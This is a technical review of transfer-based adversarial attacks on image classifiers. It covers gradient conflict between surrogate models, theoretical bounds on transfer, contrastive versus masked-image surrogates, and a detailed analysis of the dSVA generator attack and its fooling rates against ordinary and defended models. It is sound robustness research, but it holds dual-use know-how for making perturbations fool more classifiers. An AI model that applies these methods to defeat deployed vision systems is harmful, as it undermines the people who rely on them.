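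That baseline is too simple, since neighbouring pixels tend to have related gradients, which probably widens the spread. A better baseline compares the first model's gradient on one image with the second model's gradient on a different image. This keeps the typical texture of the gradients but removes any agreement specific to the image. Reported conflicts, including those between image and text targets, are easier to interpret with such a baseline.

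The calculation above also applies only to gradients of equal length. If the first gradient is ten times as long as the second and perpendicular to it, a step along their sum achieves 99.5% of the possible rise in the first loss but only 10% of the possible rise in the second. The longer gradient dominates even though the two don't conflict. If c is −0.2 instead of 0, the same step lowers the second loss. In general, a step along the sum lowers the loss with the shorter gradient whenever c is below minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer, which is −0.1 here. When the lengths are equal, this threshold is −1, so conflict can slow the rise in both losses but can't make either one fall.

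Unequal lengths also distort the direction count. Perpendicular gradients of lengths 10 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.02, which rises to 2 if both are first rescaled to length 1. Gradient diversity is exactly 1 for the unscaled pair, so its value indicates neither redundancy nor domination by the longer gradient.

An attacker can rescale the gradients in the same way before adding them. In *TREND*, where one model dominated the ordinary average, an attack that gave the models more equal influence over its direction succeeded up to 1.56 times as often, with no extra computation. The attack targeted the ensembles themselves, so this is not evidence about unseen models. Rescaling can also hurt when one model is already fooled and its gradient has become tiny, because it restores that gradient to full size and prevents the attack from focusing on the other model.

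Most attacks then keep only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which can change whether two losses conflict. Suppose the gradients are (10, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1). Their dot product is 10 − 3 = 7 and their cosine is 0.34, so a small step along the first gradient raises the second loss. A signed step along the first gradient raises all four pixels equally and changes the second loss by about 1 − 3 = −2 times the step size. The cosine was positive because one pixel had a large gradient, but the sign function gives every pixel equal weight. For signed attacks, it is therefore also useful to measure the share of pixels on which the signs agree and the dot product of one loss's signs with the other's gradient.

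### Why conflict can rise as an attack succeeds

Suppose an attacker maximises a weighted sum of two losses with no limit on the perturbation. At the best point the combined gradient is zero:

$$w_1\nabla\mathcal{L}_1 + w_2\nabla\mathcal{L}_2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{w_2}{w_1}\nabla\mathcal{L}_2$$

With positive weights, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions at the end of a successful optimisation, unless both are zero. The cosine between them therefore tends to −1 as the optimisation nears its end.

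For example, suppose the first loss increases as a point in the plane moves towards (−1, 0), the second increases as it moves towards (1, 0), and each gradient points straight at its goal. The attacker starts at (0, −3) and moves up the middle. The cosine between the gradients is 0.8 at the start, 0 at (0, −1), −0.6 at (0, −0.5) and −1 at the origin. Both losses improve all the way to the origin, although a plot of the cosine alone would make it look as if they had begun to harm each other. The origin is a compromise, where neither loss can increase further without reducing the other.

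With a perturbation budget, the gradients have to cancel only at pixels that have not reached +ε or −ε. At the best perturbation within the budget, the combined gradient at each of these pixels must be zero, because otherwise changing the pixel would improve the attack. At a pixel that has reached its limit, the combined gradient can be nonzero and point outside the budget. The cosine over the whole image therefore depends on how many pixels have not reached their limit. In the four-pixel example, the joint attack ends with every pixel at its limit, and the cosine is still 0, as it was at the start.

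This suggests measuring the cosine separately on pixels inside the limit and reporting it alongside both losses. A falling cosine is harmless if both losses are still rising. If one loss is falling well before the attack converges, the conflict, or one gradient's domination, is harming the attack. Many attacks also stop long before any optimum, so convergence doesn't necessarily explain conflict in the last few steps. For a generator, the gradients cancel only in its weights and on average over the training images, so the pixel gradients on any single image can be at any angle.

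### How angles relate to transfer

The discussion so far covers only progress on the surrogates. The target has its own gradient, t, and to first order a perturbation raises the target's loss in proportion to the cosine between the perturbation and t.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured such angles between five ImageNet classifiers, on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosines were tiny:

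| | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.04 | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | | |
| VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
| GoogLeNet | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Untargeted attacks still transferred. After a single large step along the surrogate model's gradient, which changed pixel values by about 23 out of 255 (root mean square), the other models classified only 7% to 25% of the images correctly. With random noise of about the same size, they classified 67% to 86% correctly, so the surrogate's gradient carried information about the other models.

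A large step partly makes up for a small cosine. If the losses were linear, a change of 23 at a cosine of 0.02 would affect the target as much as a change of 0.46 along the target's own gradient. An iterative attack with full access to a model fooled it on all 100 images with an average change of 1.2 to 1.6. A smaller change might have been enough, but the comparison suggests that the angle at the original image does not explain all the transfer.

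Curvature probably explains part of the rest. On one example image, Liu and colleagues moved in the direction opposite to VGG-16's gradient, which should make the correct answer more certain, but the models still reached a wrong answer sooner than along a random direction. They also found that the boundaries around the correct answer had similar shapes in all five models, which the cosine between gradients at the original image can't capture.

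The ranking of the cosines also doesn't match the ranking of the transfer rates. GoogLeNet's gradients were the least similar to those of the ResNets, but attacks made on a ResNet reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 12% to 14% and that of the other ResNets to 11% to 25%. GoogLeNet was also the model most easily disrupted by random noise, so it may just have been an easier target. A gradient cosine doesn't measure how close an image already is to a model's decision boundary.

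Steps along the gradient itself also transferred better than signed steps. Averaged over all pairs of different models, they left 18% of images correctly classified, against 27% for signed steps. But this comparison gave both kinds of step the same root-mean-square change, whereas most later papers cap the change to each pixel. Under such a cap, a signed step can use the whole budget at every pixel, while a plain gradient step with the same maximum is much smaller overall.

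### Why dissimilar surrogates can help

If two surrogates' gradients have length 1 and each has cosine a with the target's gradient, the cosine of their sum with the target's gradient is

$$\frac{2a}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = a\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}$$

Suppose two surrogate gradients have equal length and each has cosine a with the target's gradient. If they are duplicates, their sum also has cosine a with the target's gradient, so the second surrogate adds nothing. The sum's cosine rises to 1.41a if the two are perpendicular, and to 1.58a if the cosine c between them is −0.2. It rises because the sum keeps what each gradient shares with the target's, while the parts in which the two differ from each other partly cancel. A lower cosine between surrogates therefore slows progress on each surrogate but can improve transfer, provided each stays as aligned with the target's gradient.

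That condition is strong. Suppose two gradients are perpendicular and have cosines a and b with the target. Adding the second helps only if b is more than 0.41 times a. A random direction would be completely new but useless, so choosing surrogates by dissimilarity alone can add gradients that don't help.

The sum of n mutually perpendicular gradients of equal length has cosine $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them, or 0.5 for four. Liu and colleagues suggest that single steps along the gradient of their four-model ensemble sometimes failed on models in the ensemble because that gradient was almost perpendicular to each member's. That can't be right if the members' gradients have equal length, but it could be roughly true of three members if the fourth's gradient dominated the sum. The results would fit domination by VGG-16, which classified 1% to 2% of the images correctly when it was in the ensemble,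 compared with 10% to 17% for the ResNets in the ensemble. VGG-16 may also be easier to fool.

### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

*TRS* (2021) proves theorems relating the angle between two models' gradients to how well attacks made on one model, F, transfer to another, G. In the targeted version, transfer succeeds if both models classify the original image correctly and both give the altered image the attacker's chosen label. The theorems use two properties. *Gradient similarity* is the cosine between the models' gradients, at its lowest value $\underline{S}$ or highest value $\overline{S}$ over all images and labels. *Smoothness*, written β, limits how fast a model's gradient can change as the image changes. A linear model has β = 0, and a larger β means a less smooth model.

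For small enough perturbations, the probability of transfer is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{min}$ is the smallest loss for the attacker's label before the attack, B is the greatest gradient length, and ε is the length of the whole perturbation, not a limit per pixel. The square root is the same factor as in the joint step above, because in both cases a direction that helps the attack on one model as much as possible can't do the same on the other unless their gradients align.

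As an invented example, suppose the average losses add up to 0.2, $\ell_{min}$ is 10 and εB is 4. For linear models, the bound is 10% if the gradients can align perfectly and 6.3% if they are never closer than perpendicular. If curvature contributes $\beta\epsilon^2 = 1.5$, the bounds rise to 40% and 12%. Perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, because otherwise the gradient at the original image describes the loss only very close to that image.

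The same paper gives a lower bound on transfer of roughly $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where C and k depend on the separate models and the size of the attack. The guaranteed transfer therefore rises with similarity. As the models become smoother, the upper and lower bounds get closer, so similarity predicts transfer better.

These theorems explain a mechanism but are hard to apply to real surrogates. They depend on the most extreme cosine over every image and label, so a single image on which two models' gradients happen to align can push $\overline{S}$ close to 1. An average cosine, such as Liu and colleagues' 0.02, cannot replace that extreme value.

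### Experiments that change the angle

Models with similar gradients are usually alike in other ways too, so a correlation between transfer and the angle between gradients doesn't show that the angle affects transfer. Several research groups have therefore trained models to have particular angles between their gradients.

*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports such a test with 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks that read handwritten digits. The researchers trained eight pairs towards parallel gradients and eight towards perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) adds a control group of pairs trained with no constraint on the angle. It used a different attack, and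 the transfer rate was about 69% for parallel pairs, 2% for perpendicular pairs and 4% to 5% for unconstrained pairs. Unconstrained pairs already transferred poorly in that test, so most of the contrast came from making gradients unusually similar. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) extends the approach to ImageNet and to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and also finds that attacks transfer less as gradients become less aligned.

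Later experiments show that the angle between gradients is not enough on its own. *TRS* compared an ensemble trained only to reduce the cosine between its models' gradients with one trained by the full method, which also makes the models smoother. On CIFAR-10, after a single signed step with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cosine-only ensemble still classified 56.1% of images correctly and the full method 44.2%. After 50 smaller steps with half that budget, the cosine-only ensemble got none right and the full method got 50.5%. The single step uses only the gradient at the original image, which training had controlled, whereas the iterative attack moves away from that image and computes new gradients. The attacker had full access to the ensemble, so these results measure robustness, not transfer to an unseen model.

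In the 2021 study *What's in the box?!*, Abdelnabi and Fritz tested transfer directly. They trained sets of three to eight classifiers on CIFAR-10, all with the same ResNet design, to be "adversarially disjoint", meaning that an attack on one should rarely work on the others. One penalty lowered the cosine between each pair of gradients. Another moved the image along one model's gradient and penalised any rise in another model's loss. They then attacked each of three models in seven steps and measured how often the other two still gave the right answer:

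| Penalties used in training | Accuracy under transferred attacks |
|---|---|
| Cosine only | 21% |
| Transfer only | 85.9% |
| Both | 96.2% |

With the cosine penalty alone, accuracy under attack reached 30% to 40% in the first few passes through the training data, then fell even though the penalty was still decreasing. Abdelnabi and Fritz explain that perpendicular gradients prevent transfer only if the loss is close to linear. On a curved loss, two perpendicular directions can both mislead the same model. The best recipe dropped the cosine penalty after about eight passes, which suggests that separating the gradients gave the other penalty a good starting point.

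The choice of penalty may also matter. A penalty on the plain cosine is lowest when two gradients point in opposite directions. *TRS* therefore penalises the absolute value of the cosine, which is lowest when the gradients are at right angles.

Disjoint training hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which was 94.0% on average for a set of four models and 94.1% for a single model trained normally. Accurate classifiers with the same design, task and training data can have different weaknesses. However, high-confidence attacks, which push further past the decision boundary, transferred more often.

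Attacking several of the disjoint models together didn't help against the one left out. Attacks on any single model left the fourth with 88.8% to 92.5% accuracy, while a joint attack on the other three left it with 96.9%. That is higher than the set's average accuracy on unaltered images, perhaps because the test counted only images the models had classified correctly at first. The perturbations may also have helped the fourth model, because the training penalised steps that raised another model's loss but not steps that lowered it. Either way, the three surrogates' gradients differed, but none pointed usefully towards an error in the fourth.

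## Do models trained in different ways have different weaknesses?

Abdelnabi and Fritz had to deliberately train their classifiers to have different weaknesses. Models trained without that aim may share many weaknesses or few, and the case for combining paradigms depends on how many they share. If every perturbation that fools a DINO model also fools an MAE model, the second surrogate is redundant. If none does, there is little reason to expect a perturbation made on either to fool a third model. Combining them looks most promising when they share some weaknesses but not all.

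The argument about zero overlap is weaker than it looks, because the overlap that matters is between each surrogate and the target. DINO and MAE could share no weaknesses and both still be useful if the target shared one weakness with DINO and a different one with MAE.

Two models can have nearly the same weaknesses when one is fine-tuned from the other. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) covers targets fine-tuned from a public pre-trained network that the attacker also has. Across more than 20,000 simulated comparisons, attacks on the public network's features were often nearly as strong as attacks with full access to the target, so a second surrogate would have little to add. Contrastive and masked-image models are less closely related because they share no starting weights. Researchers have looked for differences in both their features and their responses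 to attacks.

### Global shape and local texture

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared two ViT-Base models trained on ImageNet. One used MoCo v3, a contrastive method, and the other SimMIM, a masked-image method similar to MAE. In each layer they measured the *attention distance*, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by the attention. They also measured how far a patch's attention depends on which patch it is, using the normalised mutual information between query position q and key position k:

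$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. A value of zero means that every patch attends to the same places.

In the later layers, MoCo's attention reached much further across the image than SimMIM's and hardly depended on the query. Nearly every patch attended to the outline of the main object. SimMIM's patches attended mostly to their own surroundings. DINO showed the same pattern as MoCo, and MAE the same as SimMIM. In a Fourier analysis, MoCo's features had more low-frequency content (slow changes across the image), while SimMIM's had more high-frequency content.

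Park and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each model's frozen features, a procedure called *linear probing*, and tested it on photographs with altered textures. MoCo relied more on shape than even a supervised ViT did, while SimMIM relied more on texture. Random high-frequency noise also reduced SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo's.

The direction of these differences is clear, but the paper only plots them and doesn't state their sizes. They shrink once the models are fine-tuned with labels, which matters if the target is a fine-tuned classifier. They also don't hold in every layer; for example, MoCo's third layer attends locally. SimMIM does better than MoCo in linear probing of the early layers and worse in the later ones, so an experiment that takes features from the same depth of both models may favour one of them.

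The two objectives complement each other in training. On two further tasks, a network trained on a weighted sum of both losses, with a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, outperformed networks trained on either alone. It scored 68.8 on a species-recognition dataset, against 66.2 for MoCo and 62.1 for SimMIM, and 42.2 on a segmentation dataset, against 39.7 and 35.4. None of these experiments involved an attack. Park and colleagues suggest that MoCo's resistance to high-frequency noise could explain other researchers' finding that contrastive models resist adversarial perturbations, but random noise is a much weaker test than a perturbation computed from gradients.

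### Patterns that only one kind of training can use

Ilyas and co-workers proposed in 2019 that the useful information in an image consists of *robust features*, which survive small perturbations, and *non-robust features*, which do not. Non-robust features look like noise to people but help a classifier predict the label. In this theory, an adversarial perturbation inserts non-robust features of a wrong class, and it transfers because other models have learned the same features.

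Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether those features are useful outside supervised learning. To extract them, they took an image x and a normally trained classifier with internal representation g. They started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels slightly to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \left\| g(x) - g(x_r) \right\|_2$$

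The result still looks like the second image, but the classifier represents it like x, and it has x's label. Repeating this across the dataset gives a training set in which only the faint added pattern matches the label. To build a training set of robust features, the method uses a classifier trained to resist attacks and puts no limit on the change.

They then trained new models on each set, by supervised learning, SimCLR, MAE and a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images. Linear probing on ordinary test images gave each model's accuracy, which they divided by the accuracy after ordinary training. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the ratios included:

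| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

MAE could also use the robust features, with a ratio of 0.672, but did poorly on the non-robust ones. On CIFAR-10, contrastive training scored 0.791 on robust features and 0.433 on non-robust ones, and the lowest non-robust score of the four methods was 0.307. (For Tiny-ImageNet the paper prints 0.134 as the lowest non-robust score, which conflicts with its own contrastive value of 0.074.)

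Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". They compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training data to trigger a particular label. Such a pattern helps a model trained on those labels but gives other kinds of model no information about the image.

The design of the experiment may explain part of the gap. In the non-robust set, the visible picture and the label don't match, so a supervised model can fit the labels only by finding the faint pattern. Self-supervised pre-training uses no labels, and the visible picture provides plenty to learn from. A self-supervised model could therefore ignore the pattern here, even if one trained on ordinary photographs would be sensitive to it.

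Li and colleagues also extracted features from the self-supervised models, this time starting from random noise. The table gives the accuracy of new models trained on those features, on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%:

| Features extracted from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive model | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-image model | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
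| Diffusion model | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Features from the contrastive model were useless for masked-image training, but features from the masked-image model helped contrastive training about as much as they helped masked-image training. This looks like partial, one-sided overlap. But the effect is small, and it vanished when the researchers started from real images instead of noise. In that setting, contrastive training on masked-image features scored 9.3%.

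### Attacks across paradigms

The same paper measures transfer directly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, perturbations transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between training paradigms. Li and colleagues conclude that the paradigm matters much more than the architecture. However, their masked-image model was a small vision transformer and their diffusion model was a U-Net, so much of the comparison between paradigms also changes the architecture. Only the supervised and contrastive models were both ResNets. The 2022 study of DINO described earlier found that both architecture and training mattered.

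The choice of loss also matters. In one test, Li and colleagues used the contrastive training loss to attack a classification task and then removed parts of that loss:

| Attack loss | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5 |
| Full contrastive loss | 70.3 |
| Without augmentations or projection layers | 59.8 |
| Plain distance between original and altered features | 33.2 |
| Label loss | 0.8 |

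The full contrastive loss reduced accuracy only slightly, but the plain feature distance cut it by more than half. A training loss can therefore be a poor attack loss, and weak transfer between training losses doesn't show that the features have separate weaknesses. Attacks such as dSVA that target self-supervised features usually use losses much closer to the plain distance.

### Transfer to hand-designed features

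If perturbations depend on shortcuts tied to one way of training, they should have little effect on a classifier whose features were not learned. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested this with the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed method that divides a greyscale image into cells and counts the edge directions in each. They made perturbations on VGG-16, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, and applied them to four classical classifiers that use HOG features.

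A single-step attack with a budget of 4/255 removed 16.6% to 59.1% of each classifier's original accuracy, depending on the classifier and the HOG settings. The same perturbations removed 14.4% of the accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features give no inherent protection.

These numbers need care, because the researchers measured accuracy on the same images they had used to fit the classifiers. Their cross-validation results, which come from images held out of the fitting, give a useful comparison for the basic HOG settings:

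| Classifier | Held-out images, no attack | Fitted images, no attack | Fitted images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 |

The kernel machine appears to lose 58% of its accuracy, but after the attack it is nearly as accurate as it was on unaltered images outside its training set. Most of the loss could come from the attack disrupting what the machine had memorised, and other small changes to the images might do the same. The nearest-neighbour result has the same problem. The linear machine had memorised very little, so its fall in accuracy from 42.0% to 27.4% is the best evidence of real transfer. The paper reports no control with random noise of the same size, and it tests one surrogate on one dataset without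 repeated runs.

The single-step attack did more damage than a ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and settings. AlexNet also lost more to the single-step attack, about 13 points compared with 7. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the longer attack overfits to VGG-16, which fits the benchmark results described earlier. But ten steps can leave some pixels short of the full budget, so smaller distortion may explain part of the difference.

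### Why both findings may be right

Measuring how useful a feature is differs from measuring how well a perturbation transfers. Li and colleagues' main experiment tests what a new model can learn from a pattern, while Hsain and colleagues test what a perturbation does to a model already trained on ordinary images. Strong random noise can lower a trained classifier's accuracy, but a network trained only on noise would learn nothing about cats. Similarly, a perturbation made on VGG-16 can disturb the edge directions that HOG counts without containing anything another model could use to learn to classify images.

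That doesn't settle the disagreement about transfer itself, which both teams measured. Some of the disagreement is about wording. The full contrastive loss lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, a relative loss of about 10%, which Li and colleagues count as poor transfer. Hsain and colleagues describe losses of 16.6% and above as substantial. The attacks also differ. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks designed to test a model directly, and perturbations fitted closely to one model may transfer less well than those from a single crude step.

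A perturbation could also have two parts, one that disturbs edges and textures generally and one that exploits quirks of the surrogate's training. The first part would then still produce some transfer across training paradigms, even if the second were purely a shortcut. Neither study separates the two parts.

### Comparing how fragile the models are

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models and one supervised ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Across 34 attack settings, the self-supervised models lost an average of 46% (MoCo v3) to 57% (SwAV, which groups images into clusters) of their accuracy. The supervised model lost 55%, the same as DINO, one of the self-supervised models.

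The paper concludes that self-supervised models are generally more robust, but this depends on the attack. With a perturbation tailored to each image, the supervised model lost 59%, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR lost 61% to 64%. With universal perturbations, where one pattern has to work on every image, the supervised model and SwAV both lost 50%, while MoCo v3 lost only 36%.

Training paradigm does not predict these results well. Three successive versions of MoCo, all contrastive, lost 71%, 52% and 46%, a wider range than across all eight models. Architecture can also reverse a ranking. MoCo v3 lost less than DINO when both were ResNets, but in the detailed results of *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, DINO lost 51% and MoCo v3 lost 61% when both were vision transformers of similar size.

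Fine-tuning changed some weaknesses more than others. A model's fragility on ImageNet barely predicted its fragility ranking after fine-tuning when the attack was tailored to each image (a rank correlation of 0.12), but predicted it well for universal perturbations (0.88). Pre-training may therefore have a lasting effect on weaknesses that are common to many images.

Çağatan and colleagues did not apply each model's perturbations to the other models, so their results don't measure how much the models' weaknesses overlap. Two models can each lose half their accuracy but fail on different images, or fail on the same images because of unrelated perturbations.

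### From features to gradients

Different features do not by themselves show that two models have different input gradients. Suppose the second model's features are a rotated copy of the first's, $f_2(x) = R f_1(x)$. The individual feature values can all differ, but rotation preserves distances:

$$\left\| f_2(x') - f_2(x) \right\| = \left\| f_1(x') - f_1(x) \right\|$$

The two feature losses are equal for every image, so their gradients are identical and the second model is completely redundant.

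Two models can also have matching features but different gradients. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in a set of images, and one model uses only the first pixel while the other uses only the second. Their features agree on every image in the set, but their gradients are perpendicular, and an attacker who changes only one of the pixels affects only one of the models.

Knowing whether models prefer shape or texture can't replace measuring their gradients either. Park and colleagues' Fourier analysis applies to features on a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The finest pattern this grid can represent repeats every two patches, or 32 pixels, whereas a perturbation can alternate from one pixel to the next. A model that recognises global shapes still builds them up from small edges, so its gradient may contain just as much fine detail as that of a texture-based model. Neither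 Park and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the pixel gradients of contrastive and masked-image models on the same image.

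## What is gained by attacking contrastive and masked-image features together?

Even without that measurement, an attacker can combine a contrastive model with a masked-image model and test whether the perturbations transfer better. Wu and colleagues did this with dSVA ("dual self-supervised ViT features attack"), presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025. They trained one generator against DINO, one against MAE and one against both, and compared how often each fooled other models.

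The DINO and MAE surrogates are both ViT-Base networks with 16-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues avoided DINOv2 because it was trained on a far larger dataset. All the generators share one convolutional design, taken from earlier attacks, and were trained for one pass over the ImageNet training images. Differences between the DINO-only and MAE-only results therefore come mostly from the training paradigm. The joint version's results are harder to interpret because it adds a second network as well as a second paradigm.

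### How dSVA trains its generator

In each training step, the generator produces an altered version x′ of every image x in the batch, within a budget of ε = 10. A surrogate with fixed weights then extracts features from both versions. The loss is the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which requires no labels, and training updates the generator's weights to lower it.

The features are the attention keys in DINO and the attention queries in MAE, both from layer 10, the second-to-last layer. Wu and colleagues chose them by experiment. Of the queries, keys, values and output tokens they tested, output tokens transferred worst, especially from MAE. Queries were clearly best for MAE, and keys were slightly best for DINO. Transfer tended to improve with depth but fell at the final layer, which they attribute to that layer being specialised for its training task. In the convolutional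 classifiers that FIA attacks, middle layers worked best.

The dSVA paper's explanation for its choice of keys and queries is less convincing. It equates DINO's query with the view the student network receives, and DINO's key with the view the teacher receives. Some contrastive methods do use "query" and "key" for two views of an image, but dSVA attacks the queries and keys inside an attention layer, and the student and teacher each compute both. The choice of keys for DINO therefore rests on a small measured difference, not on a known property of how DINO learns.

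The attack also weights the features by attention. For each original image, it averages over all heads the attention that the class token pays to each patch. This gives a map S, which is high on the patches that the network treats as important. The attack multiplies the features of both images by this map before comparing them. If it takes the cosine over all patches at once, the weighted loss is

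$$\frac{\sum_i S_i^2\, f_i\cdot f'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i S_i^2\|f_i\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i S_i^2\|f'_i\|^2}}$$

where $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the features of patch i before and after the attack. The weights enter squared, so a patch with three times the attention counts nine times as much. Take two patches with features of equal length and attention in the ratio 3 to 1. Reversing the features of the less important patch gives a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while reversing those of the more important one gives −0.8. Without the weights, both would give 0.

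Wu and colleagues also multiply the map by a constant, γ = 100, but this has no effect because it cancels between the numerator and denominator of the cosine. The attention weights would cancel too if the attack took a separate cosine for each patch. Wu and colleagues don't say whether it did, but the weighting changed their results, so they presumably took a single cosine over all the patches.

The joint version computes this loss once for each network and trains on the weighted sum, with weight λ on DINO's loss and 1 − λ on MAE's, where λ = 0.5.

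### Twelve ordinary target models

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images and twelve targets: six convolutional networks, five vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. The table gives fooling rates in percent, and the last column shows the joint version's gain over the better single version.

| Target | DINO only | MAE only | Joint | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 86.5 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 57.6 | 78.1 | 81.7 | 3.6 |
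| DenseNet-121 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 8.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.5 | 84.0 | 95.3 | 6.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 89.7 | 11.2 |
| Inception-v4 | 78.6 | 79.7 | 91.7 | 12.0 |
| Swin-B | 33.1 | 47.4 | 59.8 | 12.4 |
| MaxViT | 21.3 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 9.4 |
| PiT-B | 35.0 | 33.6 | 50.5 | 15.4 |
| Visformer | 72.7 | 63.3 | 81.4 | 8.7 |
| LeViT | 67.4 | 64.3 | 85.2 | 17.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.8 | 56.6 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
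| Mean | 65.1 | 66.4 | 79.5 | 9.6 |

The joint version did better than both single versions on every target. In their paper and conference slides, Wu and colleagues report a gain of 13.70 points, which is the joint mean minus the average of the two single means. An attacker using only MAE, the better single version overall, would gain 13.0 points by adding DINO. The 9.6 points in the table are a stricter figure because they compare the joint version with the better single version for each target, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance.

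The gain over the better single version averages 7.4 points on the convolutional networks and 12.8 on the transformers. Some of that difference arises because MAE alone already fooled VGG-16 on 94.4% of images, which left little room for improvement.

Wu and colleagues argue that the combined attack harms more models because it destroys two kinds of features. Following Park and colleagues, they describe contrastive features as global and structural, and masked-image features as local and textural. The single-version results fit this explanation only loosely. Each version was stronger on six of the twelve targets. MAE did better on average on the convolutional networks (83.4% to 78.8%), as one might expect if those networks depend heavily on texture, but it was also slightly ahead on the transformers (48.1% to 45.9%). The two largest differences, about 20 points in MAE's favour on ResNet-50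 and 22 in DINO's on MLP-Mixer, show that the two generators learned different perturbations, but they don't establish that the difference is one of shape versus texture.

CDA, an older competing generator attack, uses the surrogate's classification output in its loss. With a single supervised ViT-Base as its surrogate, CDA averaged 75.6% on the same twelve targets, about nine points more than MAE-only dSVA and about four points less than joint dSVA. It beat joint dSVA on Swin-B and PiT-B. Most of joint dSVA's advantage over its own single versions therefore disappears when it is compared with a good attack on one supervised transformer.

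The same supervised network gave only 26.1% when Wu and colleagues used it with BIA, a generator attack on intermediate features. Changing the loss on one surrogate moved the average by almost 50 points, far more than the second paradigm did. In their ablation, dSVA's own feature loss also worked less well on the supervised ViT than on DINO or MAE, for every target. They conclude that supervised surrogates limit attacks. The CDA result suggests a narrower conclusion, that self-supervised networks are better surrogates for this kind of feature loss. Nobody has yet reported results for CDA with two supervised transformers, or with one supervised transformer and DINO.

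### The balance between the two losses

Wu and colleagues varied λ in steps of 0.1 to see how much weight each surrogate should get. Transfer rose as λ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, which increased the weight on MAE. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 gave similar results, with 0.5 the best. They take the benefit of giving MAE more weight as a sign that neural networks depend on fine texture more than people do.

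A preference for λ below 0.5 could also mean only that MAE's gradient is shorter and needs a larger multiplier. Both losses run from −1 to 1, but their gradients can still have different lengths. If DINO's gradient were typically twice as long as MAE's, an equal-weight sum would favour DINO, and the two would have equal influence at λ = 1/3. Reporting the average length of each gradient would separate the two explanations.

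The sweep used fooling rates on the target models, so λ was tuned on the same models used for the final score. The layer and the choice of keys or queries were also selected this way, but those choices helped the single versions too, while only the joint version has a λ to tune. This probably gives the joint version only a small advantage, because a broad range of λ values worked almost equally well.

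### Defended models

Wu and colleagues next tested six targets built with adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training data. With ε still at 10, the joint version averaged 73.3%, DINO alone 63.1% and MAE alone 46.3%. The joint version did best on five of the six targets, and DINO alone led by less than a point on the other, an EfficientNet. The paper reports an average margin of 32.98 points over competing attacks on these models, but some of those attacks are weak. The margin over the strongest competitor, CDA with a supervised ViT, is 12.2 points.

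The gain vanished against more recent defences. This second test used eight models from RobustBench, a public benchmark of defended networks. It used a larger perturbation budget of ε = 16 because every attack did too poorly with the smaller one to allow a comparison.

| Target | DINO only | MAE only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.9 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
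| ViT-B | 23.9 | 14.5 | 21.4 |
| Swin-B | 26.3 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 22.3 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 16.0 | 11.5 | 14.8 |
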